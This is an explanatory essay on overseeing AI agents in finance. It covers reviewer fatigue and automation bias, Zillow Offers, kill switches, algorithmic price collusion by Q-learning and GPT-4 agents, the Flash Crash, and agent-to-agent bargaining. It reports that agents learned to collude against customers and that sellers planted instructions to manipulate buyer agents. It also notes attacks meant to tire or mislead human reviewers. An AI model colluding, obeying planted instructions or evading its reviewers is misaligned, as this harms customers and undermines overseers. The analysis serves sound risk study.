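Firms that don't give an agent full autonomy usually assign someone to monitor it. That person can stop catching mistakes yet keep her screen, reports and right to intervene long afterward.

### More cases than anyone can read

A supervisor who spends 30 seconds on each case can review 960 cases in an eight-hour day without breaks. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, more than 90 percent of them go unreviewed.

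Firms often have software flag suspicious cases for the supervisor. Suppose 10 of the day's 10,000 actions are mistakes, and the software flags nine of them but also flags 2 percent of the sound actions. The supervisor gets about 209 alarms that day, and about 200 of them are false. She has time to check them all, but with 22 false alarms for every real one, she will soon expect each new alarm to be false.

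Sending a human reviewer more cases can make a firm less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. By the three-hundredth approval, the reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve". If the stricter program refers 95 percent of dangerous actions but the tired reviewer stops only a fifth of those, together they would stop 19 percent. A looser program that refers only 60 percent, to a fresh reviewer who stops four-fifths of them, would stop 48 percent.

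Quiet periods weaken supervision as well. If one action in 10,000 is a mistake, a supervisor who reads 960 a day sees one about every two weeks. One regular user of AI told researchers, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." If the supervisor checks less for the same reason, she also finds fewer errors, which makes the agent look more reliable than it is.

Supervisors also lose the skill they need to spot an error or take over, because the machine does the routine work that used to prepare them for hard cases. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the "ironies of automation".

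### What happens when people check an agent's work

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. Many approval screens also make correcting harder than accepting, with one click to accept a suggestion and several steps to change it.

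In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and had them check a first version written by a coding agent. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it had an error that made automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two it had a silent error, which the checks did not detect.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed the silent errors in only 28 of 71 tasks (39 percent). When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases. A manager would therefore learn very little by asking staff whether they are sure. Time spent on a task was a better guide, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on the others.

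Participants seemed to pay closer attention only briefly after a visible failure. They fixed half of the silent errors that came directly afterward, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the true drop could be much smaller.

The experiment also supports the worry about lost skill. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17 percent of silent errors, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but a trading firm should probably still prefer a supervisor who can trade to one who only has experience using agents.

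Better displays may not help supervisors much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people checking agents' work missed small errors with large effects. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

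Experts with something at stake may supervise better than most experiments suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine had recruited online workers, who are paid by the task and had no stake in the answer. All four studies without the bias used experts doing realistic work, and the bias was much weaker in the other studies that used such experts. Experts can still fail, as Citigroup's trader did when he overrode hundreds of warnings without reading them.

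*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people agree with a system more often if they see its decision before forming their own. A trading desk could have the reviewer write down a price before seeing the agent's, at least for large orders.

### Watching samples and exceptions instead

A person can supervise an agent without approving every action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a third arrangement, human *over* the loop, to human in the loop and human on the loop. In this arrangement, a person sets objectives and reviews the agent's overall performance, and can also check random samples and reports of unusual cases.

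Sampling works well against faults that recur. Suppose a fault spoils 100 of the day's 10,000 actions, and the supervisor reads 960 chosen at random but recognises only one bad action in five. She still has about an 86 percent chance of noticing at least one, after which she can look for the rest. If only one action is bad, her chance of catching it is about 2 percent, and she reads most of the sample after the trades have gone through. Sampling can therefore show that an agent is going wrong in general, but it hardly ever stops a single disastrous order. Stopping one requires a hard limit or an approval rule.

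Automated monitors can check every action. The best evidence for them comes from software work, including Anthropic's test, in which a checking program caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment also suggests that monitors help, because people dealt with errors once an automatic check had made them visible.

That experiment also shows how monitors can mislead. The researchers had told participants that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, yet most of the silent errors got through once the code had passed those checks. In markets, a monitor can easily detect an order that is too large, but a poor investment may look normal until its price falls. None of these tests involved trading, so the case for replacing approvals in trading still rests partly on analogy.

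People can also approve fewer, more important decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing an agent's plan before it starts, having it report when it is uncertain, and flagging irreversible actions. It warns of attacks designed to tire reviewers out or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries. A firm can test its defences by planting a few bad orders in a simulated queue and counting how many its supervisor stops.

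### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, let software take over more and more of its home-buying business, then closed the business in November 2021 after heavy losses. The company had published the Zestimate, a computer estimate of a home's value, since 2006. In 2018 it launched the home-buying business, Zillow Offers, which made cash offers to homeowners, did light repairs and resold the homes.

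At first, people were heavily involved in Zillow's pricing. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that local estate agents worked out a price, Zillow compared it with the software's figure, and specialists in Seattle then vetted the offer. Rich Barton, a co-founder, returned as chief executive in February 2019 and set a target of 5,000 homes a month. Zillow then cut back the human checks to make offers faster and more cheaply.

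In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate itself as its initial offer in some markets. This removed the pricing expert from that step, according to the investors' complaint summarised in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022). Some human review remained, since Zillow Offers used pricing specialists to help resolve discrepancies in value (The Real Deal, 2021).

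House prices were rising faster than Zillow's models had forecast, so its offers were too low and it missed its buying targets. But the homes it did buy returned 5.76 percent each in the second quarter of 2021, when it aimed to stay within 2 percent of breaking even. Jeremy Wacksman, the chief operating officer, said that a good part of this came from rising prices. Fortune (2022) links the buying surge that followed to a record company-wide profit of 52 million dollars in the first quarter. However, the segment that contained Zillow Offers lost about 118 million dollars before tax in the first half of the year (Zillow Group, 2021).

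To catch up, Zillow started "Project Ketchup". The investors allege that between about June and August 2021 it raised offers to an average of 4 to 8 percent above what its software and pricing analysts indicated. These increases were called overlays. A later court order, reprinted in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026), describes them as up to 7 percent. The amounts are allegations, but Zillow itself argued on appeal that in November 2021 it had revealed the use of manual overlays.

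Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. Purchases had more than doubled from the quarter before. A rival, Redfin, had started making more cautious offers in March. According to the complaint, Zillow also tried to save money by paying contractors less, and many refused the work, so unrepaired homes piled up. The typical home Zillow sold in March had taken about 50 days to resell, and by October that had risen to 84.

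In mid-October Zillow stopped making new offers and blamed shortages of labour and supplies. On 2 November it announced it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by 304 million dollars and expected to lose another 240 to 265 million in the fourth quarter. Write-downs for the full year came to 407.9 million dollars, according to Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*. The segment lost 881 million before tax.

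Barton said Zillow was closing the business because home prices had proved much harder to forecast than the company expected, and because the business would have needed to be at least ten times larger to succeed. At that size, he said, a bad forecast could endanger the whole company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that only about 10 percent of serious sellers accepted Zillow's offers.

### The model's errors and management's choices

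Zillow's software underestimated price growth in the spring, and the company later found that the software's error rate was far more volatile than expected. The Zestimate had a median error of 7.26 percent for homes not listed for sale, which is large for a business that aimed to come within 2 percent of breaking even.

Even software that was right on average could have lost money. Suppose it valued half of all homes 7 percent too high and half 7 percent too low. If owners who knew what their homes were worth accepted only the high offers, Zillow would overpay by 7 percent on every home it bought. An expert who had visited the home could catch some of these errors, but management had cut back on experts.

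Management also chose the buying target, the overlays and the lower pay for contractors. Zillow sold its homes for an average of 387,600 dollars in 2021, so the investors' figure of 4 to 8 percent for the overlays comes to about 15,500 to 31,000 dollars a home. The write-down announced in November was about 30,000 dollars a home. If the investors' figures are right, the overlays could account for half to nearly all of it. Their true share was probably smaller, because the models' estimates had been too low in the spring and some increase was justified.

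Bloomberg Businessweek's sources blamed the way Zillow used its software more than the software itself, and the evidence mostly supports them. Zillow reviewed individual homes less but let managers raise offers across whole markets, so people could still override the software but knew less about each home. It also treated profits from a rising market as a reason to buy faster.

No court has ruled on who was to blame. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's challenge to the investors' class action (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action*). Zillow then agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the class action (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). The settlement still needs a court's approval.

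### Switching an agent off

When Zillow closed the business, it still owned more than 9,800 homes, according to Bisnow's *Zillow To Shut Down Tech-Enabled Home-Flipping Operation, Slash Workforce By 25%*. It had also signed contracts to buy thousands more. Zillow expected most of its fourth-quarter loss to come from homes it had not yet bought, because it still had to complete the purchases it had agreed to before it stopped making offers.

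A trading or payment agent leaves similar unfinished business, even if its kill switch works perfectly.

| What the agent leaves | What somebody has to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open orders | Cancel them and ask the broker which ones filled first | Cancelling everything also removes protective orders |
| Positions | Decide whether to keep, hedge or sell each one | A half-finished hedge leaves the firm exposed |
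| Pending payments | Find out which ones have gone through | Staff pay a supplier twice, or not at all |
| Access and standing instructions | Cancel tokens and scheduled tasks | The agent starts again overnight |
| Daily work | Hand it to people who know how to do it | Nobody has done it for years |

Suppose the investor's agent holds 9,000 dollars of shares and has placed stop orders to sell them if they fall 10 percent. Her kill switch cancels those orders too. If the shares then fall steadily by 25 percent before she acts, she loses 2,250 dollars instead of roughly 900.

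Stopping an agent can also cost money if it hasn't finished buying. Suppose an importer owes its suppliers 500,000 euros next month, and its agent is buying the euros in five equal parts. The importer switches the agent off after two purchases, when a euro costs 1.10 dollars. If the euro rises 3 percent before anyone buys the other 300,000, the importer will pay an extra 9,900 dollars.

Selling everything quickly is also expensive. In the earlier example, selling the 100,000 shares in one hour instead of evenly over four would raise the expected cost from 5,000 to 20,000 dollars. The extra cost is worth paying when the fault is severe. Knight Capital lost about 10 million dollars a minute, so almost any way of stopping would have been cheaper than waiting. A pricing program that loses a shop only 100 dollars a day can run until somebody is ready to take over.

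A firm also has to be sure its records are accurate before it restarts. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper rather than official policy, distinguishes restoring a service from restoring it with confidence in the data and transaction records. It recommends that firms complete unfinished work, reconcile outcomes and test their recovery. A firm that has never rehearsed these steps may discover during a crisis that the agent's log is the only record of why the firm holds a position.

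### Taking back part of a mandate

A principal can often withdraw only the part of the mandate that has gone wrong. In its October pause, Zillow stopped making new offers but kept completing purchases and selling homes. A principal can similarly put a trading agent under a sell-only rule, which lets it reduce its positions but not add to them. The principal can also remove one product from the agent's scope, lower its limits or turn approvals back on. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, has a setting that returns control to a person, who can change the details of an action before it goes ahead.

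How the principal should take back authority depends on the fault. If an agent buys too much but prices its sales well, a sell-only rule is enough. If its price data are wrong, it will also sell at bad prices, so a person should take over both buying and selling. If somebody has planted instructions for it, the principal should cut off its access at once, even if that leaves work unfinished.

A gradual exit gives the principal time to find buyers. Zillow offered about 7,000 homes to investors and began job cuts in January 2022 that were to continue through that year. In February, Barton said homes were selling faster and at better prices than projected, according to RISMedia (2022). The housing market was still strong, however, and a slow sale in a falling market could have made the losses worse.

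Taking authority back from an agent is easier if people have kept up their skills. A bond desk with 400 automated orders a day could send 20 of them, chosen at random, to traders who never see the software's price. The desk would have to pay for the traders' time every day, but it would have people able to take over and could regularly compare their prices with the agent's.

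## What happens when many agents trade with one another

Zillow's losses came from decisions inside one company, but agents at different companies can produce a bad result together while each stays within its mandate. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, and each lets a program set the price to maximize profit, but never below 22 dollars. If competition would bring the price to 27 dollars but both programs settle at 34, neither has broken a limit, and both owners see high profits because customers pay 7 dollars more. In a falling market, the owners can lose too, because each agent's sales lower the price the others get.

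### How two pricing programs learn to charge more

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that programs can reach high prices by themselves. In the study, pricing programs competed in a simulated market without instructions to collude, any way to communicate or prior knowledge of demand. They used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning.

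A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each state, here the prices that the two firms charged last time, and a column for each price the program could charge now. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that state and choosing well afterwards. If each firm has 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

In each period the program finds the row for the last prices. It usually charges the price with the highest number in that row, but sometimes it picks a price at random to see what happens. It then observes its profit and the new state, and updates the one cell it used:

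new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − *α*)*Q*(*s*, *p*) + *α*[*π* + *δ* max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′)].

Here *s* is the old state, *p* the price charged, *π* the profit earned and *s*′ the new state. The last term is the highest number in the new state's row. The learning rate *α* sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and *δ* sets how much later profit counts.

Suppose both kettle shops have been charging 34 dollars and making 100 dollars a week each. With *δ* at 0.95, 100 dollars a week for ever is worth 100/0.05 = 2,000 dollars. One program's table also gives a cut to 30 dollars a value of 2,000. The program tries the cut and makes 150 dollars that week. But its rival tends to respond by cutting its price too, so the best number in the new row is only 1,900. With *α* at 0.15, the cell becomes 0.85 × 2,000 + 0.15 × (150 + 0.95 × 1,900), or about 1,993. The program now rates the cut slightly lower than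 before, even though it raised that week's profit by half.

The rival's response is learned too, and both tables keep changing, so theory gives no guarantee that the programs will settle on anything. Calvano and colleagues therefore ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the market and looked at where the programs ended up. They measured the result with a profit-gain index:

Δ = (*π* − *π*ᴺ) / (*π*ᴹ − *π*ᴺ).

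Here *π* is the average profit per firm after the programs have settled. *π*ᴺ is the competitive profit, which each firm earns when both charge their best single-round price given the other's price. *π*ᴹ is the profit per firm if both priced like a monopoly. The index is therefore 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly.

In the standard version of the market, if one unit of profit is 1,000 dollars, a competing firm makes about 223 dollars a period and a firm sharing a monopoly makes 337. The programs made about 320 dollars, 44 percent more than under competition. This gave them an index of about 85 percent, meaning their profit was about 85 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Adding competitors lowered the index, but substantial collusion remained with three or four firms. The programs used only prices that any shopper could see, not private data like that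 at issue in the RealPage case.

Economists call high prices collusion only when they are sustained by a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes undercutting unprofitable. Without such a scheme, the programs may simply have failed to find the best price. Calvano and colleagues tested for one by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the old prices. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

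### Does the punishment work?

A replication presented in November 2026, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, casts doubt on that conclusion. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, then switched off the learning and tested how each pair behaved.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Average price | 67 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price |
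| Force one program to cut its price once | The rival cuts too in 1,013 pairs, and both return to the old pattern in 1,006 |
| Force one program to raise its price once | The rival still cuts its price, in 960 pairs |
| Pair each program with a stranger from another run | The average falls to 13 percent of the way to the monopoly price |
| Calculate the most profitable departure from the pair's usual prices | It pays 17.5 percent more on average |

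Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also found high prices. The effect looks smaller than in the original study because they measure prices instead of profits. If both firms charged the average price in their experiment, their profit gain would be roughly 86 percent, almost the same as in the original study.

The evidence for punishment was weaker. When one program raised its price, which gave its rival a better deal, the rival responded as if it had been undercut. In 914 pairs, the programs went back to the same pattern from any starting prices, so their return after a price cut is weak evidence that they were punishing it. A one-period cut did lose money in 92 percent of pairs. But in every pair except one, at least one program could have gained from some better-planned departure, and prices stayed high because neither program found it.

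The result suggests that a more capable program might have broken the arrangement, which would make this kind of collusion partly a product of crude software. It doesn't show that a competitor could easily have done so, because working out that departure required complete knowledge of the rival's table and a rival whose learning was switched off, and no real shop has either.

If high prices depend on two particular programs having learned together, replacing one of them should lower prices. When Calvano and colleagues tried this and let the programs keep learning, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then partly recovered. The recovery took tens of thousands of periods, so customers could benefit for years if prices change daily, but only for weeks if they change every minute.

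### From simulations to petrol stations

Training time is also the most common objection to this line of research. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, although they began raising prices much earlier. A shop that changed its prices once a day would take more than 800 years to complete 300,000 periods. At one change a minute, it would take about seven months and run many unprofitable experiments along the way.

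A supplier could train its program in a simulation and sell it ready-made, but the earlier test showed that separately trained programs coordinate badly. Faster learning is a better answer. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that newer programs, which use neural networks instead of a table, learned to collude faster than Q-learning programs, though only in some runs.

Language models may not need the training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents built on GPT-4 set prices in a market much like Calvano's. The agents received past prices and profits and wrote notes to use later. Within a few hundred periods, they were charging well above the competitive price. A small addition to the instructions, saying that a lower price usually sells more, led agents to charge less than those told only to pursue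 long-run profit, but still more than the competitive price. The notes of the higher-priced agents showed more concern about starting a price war. A shop owner could write either instruction in good faith without suspecting that it would affect what customers pay.

Critics also point out that most experiments test a program against a copy of itself. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reviews work in which collusion breaks down when programs meet new opponents, or when the prices they try while learning tend to be low. It also finds that giving firms unequal pricing technology can increase collusion, so variety does not reliably prevent it. The learning method also matters. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe research in which short-sighted programs reached competitive prices once they also estimated what they would have earned at prices they had not charged.

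Simulated markets leave out new products, changing costs and customers who shop around, so evidence from a real market is more convincing. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They could not see which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price in a day. Margins rose after adoption only at stations with local competitors. In markets with only two stations, margins rose only if both adopted, by 28 percent in the 2020 version of the study.

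Stations with no competitor did not gain, although they should have if the software had merely found better prices. Margins began to rise about a year after both competing stations had adopted the software, which also fits learning. But the researchers never saw the software. It may have learned to avoid price cuts, or its makers may have written a rule that matched a rival's price within minutes, which would also discourage undercutting.

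### Traders who hold back

Securities traders collude by trading less aggressively on good information. Suppose two traders both know that a share priced at 50 dollars is worth 52, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by 1 dollar. If they compete, each buys 667 shares, the price rises to 51.33 dollars and each gains 444 dollars. If they collude and each buys only 500 shares, the price rises to just 51 dollars and each gains 500 dollars. Other investors lose because they sell to the traders too cheaply and because the resulting price is further from the share's true value.

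In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated informed traders that used Q-learning. They found that the traders earned profits above the competitive level without communicating, and did so in two different ways.

When there was little random trading by others, the programs could use the price to detect an aggressive rival. They held back while the price stayed in its expected range and traded aggressively for a while after an unusual move. This resembles the punishment in the pricing experiments.

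When random trading was heavy, no program could tell a rival's order from noise, yet profits could still stay above the competitive level because the programs shared a flaw in how they learned. A program that buys aggressively just before an unlucky price move records a poor result and stops buying that way, so it never gets the better results that would correct its estimate. If all the programs learn this way, they all trade too cautiously, which happens to raise their profits as a group.

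A regulator that looks for retaliation could detect the arrangement in quiet markets but miss the shared flaw. The pricing programs that never found a profitable price cut may have had a problem more like the flaw than the arrangement. These results come from simulations of a few very similar programs. A real hedge fund that noticed its program was too timid would have good reason to fix it.

### When one sale forces another

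Agents can also harm one another by reacting to the same event at the same time. How much this matters depends heavily on how closely their decisions are related. Suppose 1,000 agents each trade a random amount a day, with a standard deviation of *s* = 1,000 dollars. If every pair of agents has a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation of their combined order is

*s*√(*N*(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)),

where *N* is the number of agents. With no correlation, their purchases and sales mostly cancel out, and the result is about 32,000 dollars. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is about 318,000, ten times as much. A supervisor who watched one agent would see the same behaviour in both cases.

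Some correlation between agents is likely, since Robinhood's own agents run on models from only two companies. 凤凰网 reports that three suppliers account for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships that British financial firms described in the Bank of England's survey. However, agents that use the same data centre won't necessarily buy the same shares, and even agents that run on the same model may have different instructions. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong argues that the danger depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how varied they are, how tightly their decisions are tied to execution, and how much supervisors can see. Nobody has yet tested Gong's framework as a whole.

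Borrowing turns common reactions into a spiral. Suppose a fund's agent must keep its holdings at three times the fund's own money. The fund owns 100 million dollars of shares, of which it has borrowed about 67 million. If prices fall 1 percent, the fund loses 1 million of its own money, and the agent has to sell about 2 million dollars of shares to get back to the ratio. In general it must sell

(*L* − 1) × *x* × *A*,

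where *A* is the value of the shares, *x* is the fall in price and *L* is the ratio. The sale lowers the price further, which forces more sales. If each 1 percent fall leads to a further fall of *g* percent, an initial fall of *x* grows to about *x*/(1 − *g*).

Suppose that sales of 50 million dollars lower the price by 1 percent, and bad news has just lowered it by 5 percent.

| Funds following the rule | Forced sales for each 1 percent fall | Value of *g* | Total fall |
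|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 5 percent |
| 10 | $20 million | 0.4 | about 8 percent |
| 20 | $40 million | 0.8 | about 25 percent |

With 25 such funds, *g* reaches 1, and the price keeps falling until other buyers step in or the funds run out of shares. Each agent has followed a sensible borrowing limit and would look more prudent than an agent that ignored the fall.

Agents without debts can add to the selling too. Those in Wang's simulation sold most of their shares during the crash of 2020, but their sales could not move the market because the simulation used that year's real prices. A backtest always leaves out the effect of an agent's own trades on prices, so an agent that does well in one may not do as well if thousands of people use it.

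### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The official account of the American "Flash Crash" shows how a narrow objective can feed such a spiral. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traces the crash to a large sale of stock-index futures. At 2:32 p.m., when the market had already fallen, an investment firm began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against further falls.

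The seller's execution algorithm aimed to make up 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Volume is usually a rough guide to how much a market can absorb, but it was misleading that afternoon because high-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. If such firms trade 10,000 contracts among themselves in one minute, a program with that rule sells another 900 in the next, even though no new buyers have appeared who want to keep them.

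In one 14-second stretch, high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. The futures price fell 3 percent in four minutes, then another 1.7 percent in about 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover even while the algorithm kept selling. The whole sale took about 20 minutes. Within the previous 12 months, the same firm had taken more than five hours to complete a sale of similar size, using a method that also took account of price and time.

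The damage spread to individual shares. Many automated traders had paused because prices were moving so strangely. Pausing was a reasonable precaution for each firm, but together the pauses left almost no buyers. Some of the remaining orders stood at absurd prices that nobody had expected to trade at. More than 20,000 trades took place at least 60 percent away from prices a few minutes earlier, some at a penny or 100,000 dollars, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

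*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that the most active high-speed firms did not change their trading pattern when prices collapsed. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty in 2016 to manipulating the same futures market with orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. How much each cause contributed is still disputed. But the crash did not require any program to malfunction, and the selling algorithm followed its instructions throughout.

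### Stopping the whole market

A principal's kill switch stops one agent, which does little when hundreds of others are selling. American exchanges therefore halt trading in all shares when the S&P 500 index falls far enough below its previous close. A fall of 7 or 13 percent stops trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 in the afternoon. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The rules in force on 6 May 2010 required a larger fall and were not triggered that day. The current rules halted trading four times in March 2020. Separate price bands pause trading in a single share when its price moves too far from its average over the last five minutes.

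A halt can stop the spiral by giving people time to find money. For each 1 percent fall, the fund in the earlier example could add about 670,000 dollars of its own to repay debt instead of selling 2 million dollars of shares. Fifteen minutes is enough for a person to arrange that, or to notice that a price feed is wrong. But if nobody adds cash or changes the agents' instructions during the halt, the agents may start selling again when trading resumes.

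Halts can also bring sales forward. An agent that expects trading to stop after a 7 percent fall has a reason to sell at 6 percent, and if many agents do so, they make the halt more likely. China introduced halts at 5 and 7 percent in January 2016. The market hit both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the scheme. The thresholds were so close that when trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of about 2 percentage points was enough to trigger the second. Crypto tokens, which many AI agents trade, have no halt that applies across all exchanges.

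### What the Bank of England fears and what it knows

The Bank of England has warned about trading agents for several years. In an early speech, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of its Financial Policy Committee, said "deep trading agents" might collude undetected or make shocks worse (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By 12 November 2026 he was warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

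In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents could respond to the same triggers in similar ways, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones (Breeden, 2026). The proposed remedies go beyond controls at single firms. Designers might build public-policy aims into an agent's objective, and authorities might have a kill switch to limit or stop trading across a market when faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Breeden also doubts that a person can realistically approve everything agents do.

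Making market stability part of an agent's objective would be difficult. An agent told to sell less in a crisis protects other traders at its principal's expense, so the principal would have good reason to choose a different agent. A rule that applied to every agent would remove that disadvantage, but someone would have to work out how much each agent should limit its selling.

The summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. It links these difficulties mainly to cyber and operational risks and to firms' dependence on the same suppliers, and does not describe any market fall caused by trading agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the Bank's committee considered agents that move customers' deposits and investments. If many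 of them moved money to get the same interest rate, a bank could lose deposits faster than it could raise cash, even if every agent worked as intended.

The committee judges that firms still make only limited use of agents in the functions that matter most to the financial system. Breeden likewise said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. In the Bank and FCA survey, too, only about two firms gave agents broad autonomy. These findings indicate that few agents are trading, but not how agents would behave if there were many.

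BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), announced on 4 June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, will put agents built on language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. Researchers will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules and look for the conditions under which their decisions become more alike. According to a BIS poster, the project will also examine how such agents behave under stress and what might change their behaviour. BIS describes the project as ongoing and has published its design and aims but no results.

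Comparing the agents with fixed rules makes sense because rule-based traders also herd, as the funds in the leverage example did. If language-model agents sell together no more often than such funds, the case for new controls is weaker. A simulation's results will still depend on the instructions researchers give the agents. A hundred agents told to "manage this portfolio" may behave far more alike than a hundred whose owners each wrote a different page of instructions.

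### Agents that bargain for people

Agents also deal with one another directly when one buys for a customer and another sells for a shop. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated such a market, with agents for 100 customers and 300 businesses. The better models came close to the best possible result for customers when the search tool showed them a few suitable businesses, but did worse when they had to search through many.

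All the models tended to accept the first reasonable offer. Microsoft found that answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. At ten to one, the faster of two equally good restaurants would win about 91 percent of orders. Restaurants would gain more from spending on faster replies than on better food, and customers would be worse off even though every agent had found them an acceptable meal. Sellers could also manipulate some models, including by planting instructions, while other models resisted almost all such attempts.

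In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded employees' real belongings for real money. In December 2025, 69 employees each received a budget of 100 dollars and told an agent what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated with one another without asking for approval, and completed 186 deals worth a little over 4,000 dollars in total.

Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people were represented by the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold items for roughly $2 to $3 more and bought them for roughly $2 to $3 less, on deals that averaged just over $20. People represented by Haiku rated their deals about as fair as those represented by Opus did. They saw a completed sale at a plausible price and could not know what a better agent would have obtained.

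The participants were colleagues trading things they could easily do without, so strangers bargaining over a car might press harder or check more. The stronger model's advantage also came at the other side's expense. Suppose a stronger model costs an extra $1 per deal and wins $2.50 from a weaker opponent. A buyer who upgrades alone is $1.50 better off. Once the seller upgrades too, the price returns to its original level and each side pays the extra $1. If either then switched back alone, they would save $1 but lose $2.50 on the deal.

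## Who answers for an agent's trade

When an agent makes a bad trade, contract law determines whether its principal has to honour it. If she does, her chance of recovering the loss from somebody else depends on financial regulation and on the terms she accepted when she set the agent up.

### Why software is not a legal agent

The law has long had rules for people who make contracts on someone else's behalf. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of American law on the subject, distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has *actual authority* to do what he reasonably believes his principal wants, based on what the principal has told or shown him. He has *apparent authority* when something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that he may act for the principal.

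Suppose a gallery owner tells her assistant not to sell a painting for less than 5,000 dollars, and he sells it for 4,000. The buyer has often seen him set prices and does not know about the minimum. The assistant had apparent authority, so the owner has to honour the sale, but she can claim the missing 1,000 dollars from him because he exceeded his actual authority. If the buyer had known about the minimum, she could have refused to hand over the painting.

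If a program makes the same sale, the owner cannot claim against it as she could against the assistant, because a program cannot own property, owe duties or pay damages. The Restatement treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, so she has to honour the sale much as if she had typed the price herself. She can claim only against the program's supplier, whose terms usually limit what it owes her.

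In a 2024 case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada suggested that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The decision suggests that courts will have little sympathy for this argument, though the case concerned misleading information rather than a contract, and other courts do not have to follow it.

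### Contracts between programs

Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew about the deal or read its terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also recognises these contracts, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind, but it does not explain when an action is attributable.

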